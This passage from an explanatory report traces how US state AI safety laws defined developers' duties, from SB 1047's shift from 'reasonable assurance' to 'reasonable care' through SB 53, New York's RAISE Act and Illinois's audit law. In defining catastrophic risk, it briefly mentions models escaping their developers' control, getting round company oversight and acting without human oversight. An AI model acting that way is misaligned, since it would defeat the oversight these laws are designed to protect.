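The amendments also replaced "hazardous capability" throughout. A protocol now had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model, or a derivative of one, "that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". A developer no longer had to choose between showing that its model was harmless and showing that the safeguards were good, because both affect the risk. The amendments also removed the reference to a model that comes close to a dangerous capability, and with it the required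 margin for safety.

This was clearer than the June text, but it put two undefined adjectives in one sentence. "Unreasonable" set how much risk the developer could leave, and "reasonable" set how sure the developer had to be that no more than that remained. Critics who thought the bill too lax or too strict would have needed to know which of the two to object to.

Other changes made the duties stricter. The older text had required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the committee worried that a company might comply just by trying not to release one. A court would probably have rejected that excuse, but the amendments prohibited such releases outright. From 2028, developers would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. A new five-member board would supervise the Frontier Model Division, which could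 change the computing threshold starting in 2027.

The committee also removed the comparison with what people could do without the model. Its staff thought the old wording might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the maker could just as easily have picked up a knife. The committee replaced the comparison with an exception for harms caused by information already publicly accessible. The staff called this imperfect, partly because the information might have come from another advanced AI model, and Wiener promised to keep working on it.

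Amended texts followed on 20 June and 3 July. Wiener had agreed to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee on enforcement and whistleblower protection. The developer's standard remained "reasonable assurance" until mid-August, when amendments changed it to "reasonable care" and replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Where the phrase may have come from

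Neither Wiener nor the sponsors appear to have explained publicly why they chose "reasonable assurance". The wording is strikingly similar to the Atomic Energy Act's, but the phrase is common in American law, and the bill's drafters could have come across it in several places.

Congress used the phrase "reasonable assurance" in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, only if there is reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Under the agency's regulations, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks. A heart valve that sometimes kills a patient can therefore meet this standard if patients would die sooner without it. Nuclear law does not allow regulators to weigh benefits against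 risks in this way when they decide whether protection is adequate.

Accountants also use the phrase. An auditor seeks reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, which professional standards describe as a high but not absolute level of assurance. A 1977 federal law requires public companies to have internal controls that give "reasonable assurances" about their transactions and assets. In 1988 Congress defined this as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. On that definition, reasonable assurance is very close to reasonable care, because both depend on how a sensible person would behave.

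SB 1047's structure looks more like accounting law than nuclear or drug regulation. The NRC and the FDA give permission in advance. Under SB 1047, as with company accounts, the company designs its own controls, a senior officer signs a statement about them every year and, after the committee's amendments, an outside auditor checks them. Accounting is therefore at least as plausible a source for the phrase "reasonable assurance" as nuclear regulation.

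The legislative record contains weak evidence for a third possibility, tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence. The Senate committee complained that the bill used forms of "reasonable" too often to be clear, and compared the word with its use in tort law. It also cited California's general rule on liability for carelessness as the existing law that the bill would supplement. These were staff remarks about the bill's many uses of "reasonable", and they do not show what the drafters had in mind by "reasonable assurance".

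### What a court would have had to decide

No court had applied "reasonable assurance" to the capabilities of an AI model, and since the bill did not become law, none had to interpret these versions of it. Precedents existed in nuclear law, but they might not have helped a judge much, because the courts in those cases were reviewing an expert agency's finding. A case under SB 1047 would have involved no such finding, so the court would have had to weigh the developer's own protocol against the attorney general's criticism of it.

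There were also no technical rules yet. The June text required the Frontier Model Division to publish guidance by 1 July 2026 on the thresholds and benchmarks for the exemption. Courts could impose penalties for violations from 1 January 2026, so a developer might have had to work under the standard for six months without that guidance.

The burden of proof was also uncertain. It would normally have fallen on the attorney general as the side that sued, so the state would have had to show that a protocol did not provide reasonable assurance. That might have been easy if the developer had barely tested its model. If the developer had tested it thoroughly but missed something, both sides could have found respectable experts, and the lack of an agreed method would have favoured the developer.

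The June text required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions. In doing so, the Division was to consider how rigorous and detailed the developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, whether the developer had followed it, and how carefully the developer had investigated the risks. Jurors in a negligence case consider much the same things. If the Judicial Council had adopted such instructions, a jury would have judged the developer's conduct more than the probability that its model was safe, even though the statute still required reasonable assurance.

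## SB 1047 in August and September 2024: the change to reasonable care

Amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August 2024 replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in SB 1047. They also moved the considerations for judging whether an AI developer had been careless into the bill's section on enforcement. Until then, those considerations had appeared in the bill only as material for draft jury instructions. LegiScan lists amended texts on 19 and 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press.

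The same amendments dropped the planned regulator, removed the penalty of perjury and barred most fines unless harm had occurred or danger was imminent. The Legislature could have made any of these changes without the others. Some affected developers more than the new standard did, and a few of the amendments made the bill stricter.

### The clauses before and after

The middle column below follows the June committee amendments, as set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Foley & Lardner (2024) describe the same protocol clause in the July bill. The last column follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to the governor. Each duty also covered derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions of the model.

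| Clause | Before August | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Protocol** | Must provide reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Must specify protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |
| **Testing** | Must identify tests and results sufficient for reasonable assurance that the model poses no unreasonable risk | Must identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model poses one |
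| **Safeguards** | Developer must implement reasonable safeguards against critical harm | Developer must take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards |
| **Release** | No commercial or public use or release if there is an unreasonable risk that the model can cause or enable a critical harm | No release, and no use beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there is an unreasonable risk that the model will cause or materially enable one |

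The safeguards clause hardly changed, because it already required only what was reasonable. The testing clause changed most. The old wording required test results that supported a conclusion about the model, while the new wording required the developer to investigate carefully, without specifying what the investigation had to show. A developer that ran excellent tests but got ambiguous results would have failed the first version and could have satisfied the second.

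The amendments also changed when a developer had to specify its tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing often proceeds by trial and error, so a developer may be unable to name every test before training. The final text required the developer to describe a testing procedure before training and to record the specific tests and results before release, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. This answered the more serious part of the complaint that developers had to vouch for a model that did not yet exist.

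### The ban on release

A developer violated the ban on release if it released a model when an unreasonable risk existed. This is the only clause in the table that never depended on assurance or care. Suppose a company tests a model for six months with the best available experts, finds nothing alarming and releases it. A month later, a graduate student discovers a simple way to make it give usable instructions for a biological weapon. The company probably took reasonable care, but on a literal reading it violated the ban, because the danger already existed on the day of release.

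A court might have avoided that result. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". The ban adds little to the duty of care if this person knows only what the company knew at release, but it is much stricter if the person also knows what the student found. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, summarised the clause as barring release if unreasonable risks "are found", which makes the ban depend on the developer's own assessment.

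The stricter reading fits the text better. The Legislature wrote "reasonable care" into several neighbouring clauses but left it out of this one, and courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate. The bill's factors for judging reasonable care would not directly apply to the ban either. However, a risk is always an estimate based on some body of evidence, and a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for missing a risk that nobody could have known about.

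The ban kept part of the older approach, because it set a limit on risk that applied before release and did not depend on the developer's effort. Nuclear law pairs such a limit with reasonable assurance, as did the clauses on the protocol and the tests in earlier versions of SB 1047. After August the bill still set a non-numerical limit on risk, but it no longer specified how sure a developer had to be of staying within it.

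Late changes broadened the ban in some ways and narrowed it in others. Foley & Lardner had pointed out that the July bill did not mention private use, so its effect on companies that kept a model in-house was unclear. The final ban covered companies that used a dangerous model in their own business without selling access to it. But it required a risk that the model *will* cause a critical harm, where the earlier text had said *can*. A model able to plan an attack might therefore be allowed if strong safeguards made an attack unlikely.

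The words "materially enable" also limited a developer's responsibility. According to the sponsors' summary, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's model. If so, the developer would not be responsible.

The August amendments also added a $10 million minimum to the definition of a fine-tuned model, so that people who modified a model cheaply would not count as developers. The amendments put the same minimum in the definition of a derivative. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $5,000 was not a derivative, so the original developer's duties about derivatives did not cover it. This was probably a drafting mistake, because the sponsors' summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version. Developers still had to explain in the protocol how they assessed the risk of later modifications.

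### What negligence law means by reasonable care

A driver who runs over a pedestrian is liable only if the pedestrian shows that the driver was careless and that a careful driver would have avoided the accident. American courts have decided a great many such cases, and several of the rules they established would have mattered to an AI developer.

People have to guard only against harm that a reasonable person could foresee. That can include harm caused by strangers' bad behavior, even if nobody could have foreseen the exact sequence of events. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a contractor had left a bulldozer on a hilltop overnight. Some young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it and abandoned it. It travelled about a mile, went through a house and badly injured the people inside. The California Supreme Court held that the contractor had a duty to take reasonable care to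 stop strangers from setting the bulldozer in motion.

The case resembles the kind of AI misuse people worry about, because the owner of a powerful machine had made it easy for someone else to do damage with it. SB 1047 listed an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid as a harm, so a developer could not easily have called such an attack unforeseeable. It could still have argued that nobody could have foreseen the attackers' method. Calvin gives a related reason for the amendment, which is that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm.

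Common practice in an industry is evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not conclusive. The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device. The rule is especially important in frontier AI, where there are few companies, their practices are recent, and competition gives all of them a reason to hurry.

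Hand gave the best-known account of how much care is enough in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor during the war, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and had he been aboard he could have called for help in time to save it. Hand reduced the question to three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the loss if it happens (L). Leaving out a precaution is careless when

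**B < P × L**

Here P is best understood as how much the precaution would reduce the probability of harm. In an invented example, an attendant costs $10 a day and prevents a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of losing $50,000 of barge and cargo. The expected loss is $50 a day, so the owner should pay for the attendant. If the chance were only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $5 a day, and the owner could reasonably leave the barge unattended.

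California juries do not work through this formula, and they may weigh things that have no price. But the formula shows how negligence differs from nuclear law. Under negligence law, any precaution may in principle be too expensive to require, while nuclear law does not allow cost to lower the standard of adequate protection.

The standard can still be strict about catastrophes. When the potential loss is thousands of deaths, even a very small probability can justify a very large burden, including delaying a product for months. But the largest burden that can be justified is proportional to the probability, so if two experts' estimates of the chance of an AI-assisted attack differ by a factor of 100, the burdens they can justify differ by the same factor. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but nobody had comparable data for an AI model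 in 2024.

A person suing for negligence must usually show that the defendant was more likely than not careless. The state would probably have had the burden of proof under either version of SB 1047, but the change to reasonable care altered what it had to prove. A gap in the developer's evidence is itself a reason to think that a protocol doesn't provide reasonable assurance. To prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, the state also has to show that a careful developer would have filled the gap.

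### The bill's own factors

SB 1047 did not leave "reasonable care" entirely to the common law, the body of rules that judges have built up in past cases. Section 22606(b) listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
3. how the protocol, both as written and as carried out, compared with the protocols of companies whose models were about as powerful
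4. the rigour and quality of the developer's work to identify, record, assess and control the risks of critical harm

The second factor by itself would have encouraged developers to write modest protocols, because a company that promises little can easily keep its promises. The first and third factors would have worked against this, since a court would have compared a modest protocol with better ones. The comparison would have been easier than in most negligence cases, because developers would have had to publish their protocols with only limited redactions.

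But the third factor compares developers with one another, so if they all tested their models poorly, each could still call its protocol comparable to the others. The words "not conclusive" would have allowed a court to apply the rule from the tugboat case and find the whole industry careless, but the court would have needed another source for what good testing looks like.

Section 11547.6 of the final bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, to issue guidance by January 2027 on preventing unreasonable risks, including more specific versions of the developers' duties. Developers only had to "consider" this guidance, along with industry best practice and publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Campus Technology's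 *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) overstates this requirement by listing adherence to NIST safety standards as an element of reasonable care.

Technical rules have a stronger effect in nuclear law than California's guidance would have had under SB 1047. Meeting the nuclear rules normally supports a finding that a plant is safe enough. A developer that followed all of the guidance would have had good evidence of care, but no presumption in its favour. A developer that departed from it for good reasons might also have been careful.

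The four factors did not explicitly include the cost of a precaution or the benefits of a model. But a court would probably have considered both, because they are part of the ordinary meaning of reasonable care and the list was not exhaustive.

### Changes to the regulator and the penalties

The amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill. According to Calvin, the sponsors gave its three most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing binding rules for auditors. The amendments also expanded the Board of Frontier Models from five members to nine and required it to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. Developers would have lost a specialised office to deal with, but the state would have kept much of that office's authority over technical questions. Neither the Division nor its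 replacement would have approved models before release.

The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. A senior officer still had to sign an annual statement of compliance, now addressed to the attorney general. Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, describes these statements as carrying less legal weight than the sworn ones. But the statement had to include an assessment of the risk that the company could follow its protocol and still fail to prevent a critical harm. That requirement is another remnant of the older approach, because it concerns how far anyone can rely on the protocol and not only how carefully the company prepared it.

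The changes to the remedies were more complicated than most accounts suggest. This table compares the June committee's summary with the final text.

| Remedy against a developer | June amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty based on training cost | Available without harm | Only if the violation causes harm or poses an imminent threat to public safety |
| Injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something | Only in response to harm or an imminent threat | No such condition in the bill |
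| Order to delete the model or shut it down | Named, on the same condition as an injunction | Not named |

Before August, the state could fine a company for a bad protocol but could not obtain an injunction until harm had occurred or was imminent. Afterwards, it could seek an injunction early but had to wait to collect a fine. Calvin adds that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the state would have needed to show more than a technical violation. An attorney general who learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without testing it could probably have met that requirement.

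Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) goes too far in saying that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The harm requirement applied to the main civil penalty, not to every lawsuit, and the harm did not have to be critical. Bodily harm to one person or damage to property was enough if the violation had caused it.

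Still, the loss of early fines mattered, because a fine for a bad protocol can make a company improve it before anyone is hurt. A fine after a disaster deters a company only if it expects to be caught and can afford to pay. The final bill also allowed damages, but no company could pay the full cost of a pandemic, and a company that expects such a disaster to bankrupt it has less reason to care how large the damages are.

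Other amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, which the earlier text required them to send to the Division. The start of annual outside audits moved from 2028 to January 2026, a year before the state's rules for auditors were due. But the audit would no longer end in a certificate that a developer needed before release.

### Anthropic's two letters

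On 23 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, and offered to support the bill if the Legislature amended it. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the company wanted to hold developers responsible for causing catastrophes rather than enforce rules before any harm occurred.

In the letter, Anthropic argued that safety testing was too new for the state to prescribe how to do it. The company had written one of the first policies of this kind for its own models and had found many ambiguities when it applied the policy to a product. It objected to large penalties for failing to meet standards such as "reasonable assurance" when no harm had occurred. It proposed instead that after a catastrophe, a court should consider the quality of the developer's protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken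 reasonable care.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill contained |
|---|---|
| Before harm, enforcement only for failing to adopt, publish or follow a protocol, for false statements about it, or for an imminent catastrophic risk | No training-cost penalty before harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions possible for any violation |
| Companies decide what goes into their protocols | Companies choose the methods, but the bill lists what each protocol must cover |
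| The protocol's quality counts in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | It counts, and not only after a catastrophe |
| No Frontier Model Division | Division abolished, with its main tasks moved to another agency |
| No rules on uniform pricing | Removed |
| No duty on computing providers to check their customers | Kept |

The final text restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked, but restricted injunctions less. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a company that failed to publish a protocol. Under the final text, the state could seek an injunction against such a company, but not the penalty based on training cost unless someone had suffered harm or was about to. The attorney general could still seek an injunction to enforce any duty in the bill before any harm occurred.

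Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs" (quoted in techyes). He added that the company was not certain of this, and listed the early injunctions and the state's powers over audits among its remaining concerns. *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the company's position as "cautious favor".

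The letters show that Anthropic proposed a role for reasonable care and that the Legislature adopted much of its plan, but not that Anthropic alone caused the change of standard. Calvin credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. According to Brookings, false claims about having to prove models safe probably also played a part.

### Less rigour and more legal certainty

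Calvin gives two more reasons for the new standard. It made clearer that the bill was about testing and reducing risk, and it was the most common standard in existing tort law. Brookings judged that "reasonable assurance" had probably demanded more care and more confidence, but that "reasonable care" has hundreds of years of precedent. It thought the change would likely make safety less rigorous and the law more certain.

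The loss of rigour would have been clearest when a developer had run every known test and still did not know whether its model was dangerous. Under the earlier standard, the developer could not have adopted an adequate protocol, because it lacked reasonable assurance. Under reasonable care, it could have argued that nobody could have done better. But a careful person sometimes decides not to go ahead. A surgeon who cannot tell whether a patient will survive an optional operation may be careless to perform it, however skilfully. A court could have taken the same view of releasing a model whose dangers nobody could measure, and the outcome would then have been the same under both standards.

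The change to reasonable care made the bill's standard somewhat more certain. Judges could have relied on precedent to decide which questions to ask, what evidence to admit and who had to prove what. But developers could not have learned from precedent how many attempts to break a model's safeguards are enough, because no court had decided such a case. Drivers and doctors can find out what reasonable care requires from thousands of earlier disputes and from settled professional habits, while frontier developers had only a few company policies, most less than two years old.

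This is why the complaint that the new standard was vague is partly fair. "Quality" and "rigour" are hardly more precise than "reasonable". But the earlier standard was no more definite, because reasonable assurance was defined only as falling short of certainty. The delay in fines also made vagueness less risky for developers, because a developer that misjudged the standard without causing or threatening harm risked an injunction but not the main penalty.

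The sponsors' summary instead argues that the change imposed nothing new. Under ordinary tort law, everyone, including AI developers, must take reasonable care or risk paying for the foreseeable harm that follows. Brookings agrees that the bill mostly clarified an existing duty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill's main addition to current law was transparency.

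This is right as a general principle but less certain as a prediction of what a court would do. Someone injured in an AI-assisted attack would first have to persuade a judge that the developer owed a duty to strangers harmed by a criminal, and courts do not always extend the duty that far. The victim would then have to show what tests the developer had run, probably without access to its records. SB 1047 stated the duty explicitly, required developers to keep records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, and let the state sue before anyone was harmed. If ordinary law already required the same care, these additions were the bill's main purpose, and opponents could not fairly call the duty of care itself a heavy new burden.

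The August amendments changed the bill's legal effect by removing a regulator, a criminal penalty and most early fines, but some opponents thought they were cosmetic. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called them "window dressing" that did not address the real criticisms. Many of the bill's critics thought the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the building of models. The features that mattered to them, including the protocol and the ban on release, remained in the bill.

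Developers who publish their models for anyone to download still had reason to worry. The final text made clear that they did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control. But Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that releasing a dangerous model openly was not reasonable care, whatever safeguards it had at first. Brookings adds that a jury could decide the same under existing tort law.

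### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his veto message, he objected mainly to the bill covering only the largest and most expensive models. He thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that regulating only the large ones could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

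Newsom did not give the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care as a reason for his veto. In his veto message, he used neither phrase and did not discuss how sure a developer should be that its model is safe. His remark about strict standards comes closest, but he was complaining about which functions the standards covered. His objection to the size threshold would have applied equally to the July version. The veto is therefore poor evidence that the new standard was too strict, too weak or too vague.

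Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting to protect the public. He supported safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. That position is hard to reconcile with the August decision to delay most penalties until after harm had occurred, although he did not criticise that decision in his veto message. After the veto, he convened a group of experts on frontier models to propose a framework for regulating them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

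## State laws passed after the veto

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December, and Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. All three laws require large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. None now limits how dangerous a model may be when its developer releases it. New York's legislature passed such a limit but repealed it before the law was due to take effect.

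### The published framework in SB 53

SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies has to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

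- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies when a model might
- how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- its use of outside evaluators
- the risks of its own use of its models, such as a model getting round the company's oversight

Under SB 53, a company has to disclose its thresholds, but it chooses them. In nuclear regulation, by contrast, the AEC set the limit on fuel cladding temperature in a calculated accident, and a plant's owner could not substitute a higher one. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

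The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers the framework has to cover, but its numerical thresholds are not a safety level and do not stop a company from releasing a model that poses one of those dangers. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

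The July 2025 version of the bill required a developer whose release "would pose a catastrophic risk" to publish its reasons for going ahead, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law dropped that duty. It requires the developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role outside parties played and the other steps it took under its framework. A company can report a catastrophic risk and release the model the same day if its framework allows it.

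The Legislature comes closest to a general standard of conduct in its opening findings, where it says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Due care means the same as reasonable care. But legislatures use findings to explain why they acted and do not normally impose duties through them, and the section on penalties does not mention due care.

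### Penalties for departing from the framework

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty for breaking the framework makes a company's promise legally binding. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law.

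The safety that duty provides depends on what the company promised. Suppose two companies test how often a novice, with a model's help, completes a difficult step in making a dangerous virus. Company A's framework forbids release if the success rate is above 20%, while Company B's limit is 60%. Each releases a model with a 40% success rate and the same safeguards. The public faces the same danger from both, but only Company A has broken the law, and it would have avoided a penalty if it had set its limit as high as Company B's.

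Under SB 1047, a court would have judged the quality of a company's protocol and compared it with those of other companies, so developers would have had less reason to make weak commitments. SB 53 does not provide for such a comparison. The attorney general can fine a company whose framework omits one of the ten subjects, but a company might cover the subject of thresholds by stating that it "considers all relevant evidence" when setting them, which commits it to very little.

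Company A could also change its framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, the statute would let the company raise its limit to 60% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the old framework bound the company until it published the new one, and the statute does not settle the point. Either way, the public would eventually learn that the company had relaxed its limit just before a release.

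Under the law, a false statement about compliance is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but there is no matching exception for failing to comply. A $1 million fine is small for the companies the penalty covers, at most 0.2% of yearly revenue, although fines for several violations could add up. An earlier draft allowed penalties of up to $10 million.

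### The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a large developer could not release a frontier model whose deployment carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Like SB 1047's ban on release, this limited risk without setting a number, and it applied no matter how carefully the developer had tested the model.

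Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the whole article that the 2025 bill created and replaces it with a new one of the same name.

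Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended RAISE Act no longer includes the bar on release or the requirement for an annual audit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also lowered the penalties and delayed the law's start.

| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit on release** | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
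| **Independent audit** | Every year | None |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Takes effect** | Replaced by the amended version | 1 January 2027 |

Hochul's complaint about specificity is fair when applied to "unreasonable risk", since the bill did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. The amended law is more definite about what a company must publish, but it no longer addresses how safe the company's model must be. Legislators also copied California's finding about due care almost word for word, so New York's law, like California's, states that care is important but does not require companies to take it.

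New York gave a regulator more power than California did. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write rules under the Act and enforce it. It can do both through a new office, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Nuclear regulators used a similar power to turn "adequate protection" into limits on temperature and chemical reactions, but the department has no comparable phrase to work from. It could probably require companies to describe their thresholds in more detail. If it tried to forbid the release of models above a certain risk, developers would argue that the legislature had deliberately deleted that rule.

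### What an Illinois audit must conclude

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each audit examines the company's compliance with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance.

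The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version (the text that one chamber sends to the other), lists what the auditor's report has to contain:

1. whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks, disclosures and audits
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
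3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its duties
4. the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest
5. the lead auditor's signature certifying the results

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that the audit reports required by the signed law must evaluate substantial compliance and assess internal controls. The reports do not have to find that the model is safe or that the company's thresholds are strict enough. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as examining "model risks and mitigations", but they do so only indirectly. Because the developer has to comply with its own framework, the auditor must check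 whether it ran the risk assessments and installed the safeguards it promised there, but does not have to decide whether those were the right ones.

The audit could be demanding within its scope. Under the engrossed text, the auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it may impose security rules, such as restricting notes or allowing documents to be read only on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

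The engrossed text sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Failing to have an audit is a violation. A critical audit report may give the attorney general evidence that the company broke its framework, but it is not itself a violation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests the law may mark a shift from disclosure alone to verification by outsiders. That is accurate if "verification" means checking what the company did against what it said it would do.

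### Reasonable assurance in an audit

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This clause could indirectly bring the phrase "reasonable assurance" into AI law, though it doesn't use the phrase itself. Accountants use the phrase when they audit a company's accounts, and their rules for checking other kinds of statement distinguish an examination, which gives reasonable assurance, from a review, which gives only limited assurance.

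In auditing, "reasonable assurance" describes how confident the auditor is in a statement, which here would be that the developer substantially complied with its obligations. The phrase therefore applies to something different from what it applies to in nuclear law or applied to in SB 1047.

| Where the phrase applies | Who must be confident | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licensing | The NRC | The plant gives adequate protection |
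| SB 1047 in July 2024 | The developer | Following its protocol will not produce a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| An Illinois audit, if auditors apply the accounting standard | The auditor | The developer substantially complied with the Act, including its own framework |

Suppose an auditor visits Company B, whose framework allows release at a success rate of up to 60%. The auditor confirms that the company ran the test, recorded a score of 40%, and installed the safeguards it promised. The auditor could then issue a clean report with reasonable assurance. Company A, whose limit was 20%, would receive a critical report about an equally dangerous model. A reader who took "reasonable assurance" in the nuclear sense would conclude that Company B's model was safer.

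It is also unclear how well the accounting standards will transfer. A financial auditor can compare a ledger with invoices and bank records, using methods the profession has refined for decades. Nobody has an equally settled method for deciding whether a company tried hard enough to find a dangerous capability. It is easier for an auditor to check that a promised test took place than to judge whether the test was any good.

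### California's verifiers and registered auditors

California turned to outside checking in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, on designated verifiers, and AB 1405, on registered auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the attorney general to designate private organisations that would certify AI developers. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself if someone sued over an injury, which would have linked certification to negligence law.

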